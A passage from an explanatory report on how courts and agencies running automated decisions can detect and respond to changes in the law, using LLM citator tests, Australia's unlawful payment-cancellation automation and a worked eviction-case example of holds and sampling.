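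The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, is building an open citator with language models. Gao describes a test on 149 overruled Supreme Court decisions and a larger random sample of others. A program located each reference and gave the model the six sentences before and after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find more than 90% of the overrulings, while Mistral Large was the only one whose alerts were right more than 80% of the time. The models in this test and the other two are now old, so current systems would probably do better.

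Subtler treatment still causes problems. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that several models rejected valid citations when the passage distinguished or criticised another case, though each of its test sets had fewer than 40 examples. Human experts also disagree about such references. For the Free Law Project's next benchmark, at least two experts read each citation and a third settles disagreements. The project added the label "ambiguous" for references on which the experts could not agree (Gao, *Citator Expert Annotation Project*, 2025). A court could send all such references to a lawyer.

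### From an alert to a list of cases

An alert names a statute or a precedent, but a routing system must determine which files to hold. A negative label may concern a part of the precedent that doesn't matter to those files. A research guide from Vanderbilt University warns lawyers that a court may have treated a case negatively on a different issue from the one they are citing it for. If a higher court overrules only what the posted-notice precedent said about legal costs, the machine can keep deciding posted-notice cases.

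The court therefore needs a record that connects legal sources to issues, and issues to files. It could work like this:

1. Lawyers list the issues that arise in the cases the machine decides, such as whether a posted notice is valid.
2. For each issue, they record the provisions and precedents that govern it, and the point each one supports.
3. For each issue, they write a test that finds the relevant files, using a coded field or a search of the text.
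4. When an alert names one of the recorded sources, a lawyer reads the new text and confirms which issues it affects and from what date.
5. The system sends every file that matches those issues to an adjudicator, whatever the model's confidence.

A change in the law is easier to trace through a program that applies written rules than through a trained model. In *Accommodating Change*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention "isomorphic" representations, in which the program's structure follows that of the legislation, so an amendment to one section shows which part of the program has to change. They also suggest labelling each test in a program based on case law with the decisions it came from. A model trained on past outcomes has no separate part for each precedent, so lawyers have to keep a record of the relevant decisions outside the model.

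### An agency that changed the law but not the system

Courts and agencies have published very little about how they suspend or update automated decisions when the law changes. The most detailed account describes a failure and comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation into the cancellation of Australian unemployment payments.

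Jobseekers in Australia must complete tasks such as attending appointments. If someone repeatedly failed to do so, an official decided whether they had a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. If the official recorded none, the computer system cancelled their payment. Under the law until April 2022, the agency "must" reduce or cancel the payment in such a case. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The system kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, affecting 964 people.

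An alert could not have told the employment department about the amendment any sooner, because its own staff had prepared it. In April 2021, a year before the change took effect, the agency that ran the payments asked the department what removing "must" would mean. The department replied that it did not intend to change existing processes. Nobody connected the new wording to the step in the program that depended on "must". The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department's policy team had assumed its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy team understood the effect of the new wording.

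The agencies' quality checks also missed the error. A check that compares decisions with internal procedures cannot detect that the procedures are out of date. The Ombudsman's guidance on automated decisions therefore recommends starting tests from the legislation and repeating them whenever someone modifies the system. A change in the law should also trigger a test, because in this case the law changed without anyone modifying the system.

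The 964 cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the new discretion. Officials who exercised it might still have cancelled some of the payments. An outcome-based monitor would have needed independent decisions by officials who knew about the discretion, and the system produced none.

The suspension was also late and at first too narrow. The Ombudsman found a significant delay between the discovery of the problem and the suspension in July 2024. It covered only cancellations under one section of the Act, and the system kept cancelling payments under another until 24 September, affecting a further 45 people.

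Restarting took much longer. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* describes a legal review of the decisions and a separate review of the computer system. The system review, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, examined the legislation, the business rules and the system's logic, and included interviews with staff. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it concluded that the system's logic did not match the intent of the legislation. Shepparton News reported that Simon Duggan, the department's secretary, told senators the repairs would take a long time because making these parts of the system lawful again was more complex.

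The department resumed cancellations in late October 2026, more than two years after the first pause. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the department promised the "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training. Welfare groups objected that the legal concerns remained unresolved (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026).

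### Changes that produce no clear alert

The Australian amendment was easy to find, but courts can also change the law without overruling any case by name. *Describing the Development of Case Law* (Henderson and Bench-Capon, 2019) gives an example from the law on dangerous goods. In *Cadillac v. Johnson*, a court held that the maker of a faulty car was not liable to the person it injured, because a car is dangerous only if defective. In *McPherson v. Buick*, another court found the maker liable on very similar facts by widening the category of dangerous things. In their analysis, the decision in *Cadillac* still stands, but the case no longer works as a precedent. A program that searches for the word "overruled" would miss this kind of change.

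Judges may present a new result as the old law. In 1981, the US Supreme Court held in *Robbins v. California* that the police needed a warrant to open packages they found in a car. A year later, in *United States v. Ross*, it allowed such a search when the police had good reason to search the whole car. The Court rejected the "precise holding" in *Robbins*, but also described its own rule as one it had followed consistently throughout its history.

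A reinterpretation does not change a statute's text, so an amendment feed does not register it. For example, the 2025 immigration bond decision gave a new meaning to a 1996 provision. A citator that covered the Board of Immigration Appeals could have flagged that decision, and would later have listed the federal rulings that rejected it. But it could not by itself have determined which rule applied to a particular detainee. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo argue in *When Precedents Clash* (2024) that a model of precedent must account for the hierarchy of courts and the dates of decisions. The Free Law Project has not yet built this into its citator, though it plans to include which courts can overrule which others.

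The scope of a ruling can also be uncertain. Even a lawyer who read *Alice* the day it was decided could not have listed every patent application it would affect. Some of the later change came from the patent office's guidance to examiners, so an agency should also watch official guidance.

Trial courts can also change how they apply the law without a ruling from a higher court. For instance, judges might gradually demand stronger proof that a tenant saw a posted notice, in short decisions that no publisher collects. Only decided outcomes, or a sample of cases that humans re-decide, would reveal this change.

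### Warning signs before a precedent falls

Don Berman and Carole Hafner, a lawyer and a computer scientist, proposed in 1995 that a system should also warn its users when a precedent is becoming unreliable. Their main example, as Sartor, Araszkiewicz and colleagues describe it in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, involves two New Yorkers who have a car accident in Ontario. The injured passenger sues the driver. New York allows such claims, but Ontario restricts them. Older precedents applied the law of the place of the accident, so the passenger would lose. But in contract cases, courts had begun to apply the law of the place most closely connected to the dispute, which here would be New York. The contract cases weaken the older precedents, despite having little in common with a car accident, because they answer the same question about which law applies.

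Berman and Hafner listed five "red flags". Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues later assessed how easily a system or its users could notice each one. The table applies the five flags to the posted-notice precedent.

| Warning sign | Eviction example | How easily someone could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A court explicitly overrules the precedent | The highest court rejects it by name | Easy, if someone monitors the decisions |
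| A court implicitly overrules it | A tenant wins on the same facts, and the opinion does not mention the precedent | Possible, by comparing the decision with the system's prediction |
| A court rejects its reasoning in a different kind of case | A court refuses to accept a posted summons in a debt claim | Hard, because the system may not cover debt claims |
| Courts keep adding exceptions | Posting becomes invalid for shared entrances, then for absent tenants | Only after a series of decisions |
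| Courts in many fields change their priorities | Proof of receipt starts to outweigh the sender's convenience | Difficult and unreliable |

The comparison for implicit overruling is useful because it needs only one decision from a higher court. The court using the model enters the facts of that decision and checks whether the prediction matches the result. A mismatch is weak evidence by itself, because tenants won 10% of posted-notice cases even under the old rule, and appeals often involve close cases that are hard for a model to predict. But a mismatch does give a lawyer a reason to read the judgment for an implied change.

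Henderson and Bench-Capon draw on Edward Levi's 1948 account, in which courts create a rule, refine it, and replace it when it has too many exceptions to remain coherent. A court could watch for this by counting the exceptions to each precedent in its record, but the count would not show when courts will replace the rule.

Berman and Hafner also proposed an algorithm that combines the signs into a measure of how much a precedent has weakened. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues note that the algorithm does not explain how to identify the signs, and that researchers have not really tested it on data. Its false alarm rate is therefore unknown. They also warn against changing a system after one surprising decision, since later courts may ignore it, and suggest attaching a note to any prediction that relies on the doubtful precedent. This works if a lawyer reads the prediction, but nobody reads the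 note when the machine issues decisions by itself, so a serious warning should then send the case to an adjudicator.

### The eviction ruling, from alert to renewed automation

Suppose the higher court rejects posted notices on a Monday. A citator flags the old precedent on Tuesday, and the court's record links that precedent to the issue "notice posted on the door". A lawyer reads the judgment and confirms by Wednesday evening that it applies to pending cases. From Thursday, the system sends every posted-notice file to an adjudicator. By then, the machine has made about 16 additional wrong decisions, at a rate of 160 a month. A monthly sample of 30 re-decided cases would have found the problem after about 160 such decisions.

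The court then has to find and correct those 16 decisions, and make sure that its adjudicators know about the ruling.

Over the next month, adjudicators decide about 200 posted-notice cases, which takes about 200 hours if each case takes an hour. The court then has an outcome for every case on the affected issue, so the usual problem of selective labels does not arise there. Landlords win 20 of the 200. The adjudicators notice that in many of these 20 cases the tenant admitted receiving a copy by hand, and the court adds a field for this to the case form.

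The court can now consider automating these cases again. A model that predicts a tenant win in every posted-notice case would be right in 180 of the 200, or 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The new field might improve on that. Before the restart, lawyers use pairs of invented cases to check that changing the method of delivery changes the prediction. The court then resumes automation, but for a few months adjudicators re-decide one in five of the cases, or 40 a month. If the model's accuracy were 70%, they would expect to find about 12 errors a month, compared with 4 at 90%.

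### Holding too many cases or too few

The lawyer who sets up the hold also has to decide which files it covers. Suppose 400 files a month involve some dispute over notice, 200 of those are posted-notice files, and 30 of those 200 cite the overruled precedent. Suppose also that adjudicators apply the new rule correctly. The table counts only the errors caused by the ruling.

| Cases held | Number a month | Additional errors avoided | Additional errors remaining | Hours per error avoided |
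|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files that cite the old precedent | 30 | 24 | 136 | 1.25 |
| All posted-notice cases | 200 | 160 | 0 | 1.25 |
| All disputes over notice | 400 | 160 | 0 | 2.5 |
| All eviction cases | 1,000 | 160 | 0 | 6.25 |

The narrowest hold prevents as many errors per hour as the correct one, so it looks equally efficient, but it leaves most of the wrong decisions in place. A text search can create the same problem if it finds "posted on the door" but misses "taped to the entrance".

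On the first day, it may be unclear which cases the ruling covers. The court's reasoning might also invalidate notices sent by email, for example. Suppose there are 100 such cases a month and the lawyer sees a 25% chance that the ruling covers them. If it does, the machine would get 80 of them wrong, so holding all 100 avoids an average of 20 errors a month. At one hour of work per case, that is five hours per error avoided, which seems worthwhile if an error could make someone lose their home. The court can release these cases as soon as a later decision settles the point.

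A hold that is too wide is also easier to discover than one that is too narrow, because it creates a backlog and people complain. The cases that a narrow hold misses look routine and receive confident decisions, as when the Australian system continued to cancel payments under the second section. The court should therefore continue to have humans re-decide a random sample of the cases outside the hold.

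The harm from a wide hold also depends on what happens to people while they wait. When the Australian department paused cancellations, jobseekers kept the payments that the system would have stopped. The pause covered many people, and the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations under the paused rules in a single year. A hold on new benefit claims would instead leave applicants without money until an official reached their file. The agency could then make provisional payments during the hold, or narrow the hold and check more of the cases outside it.
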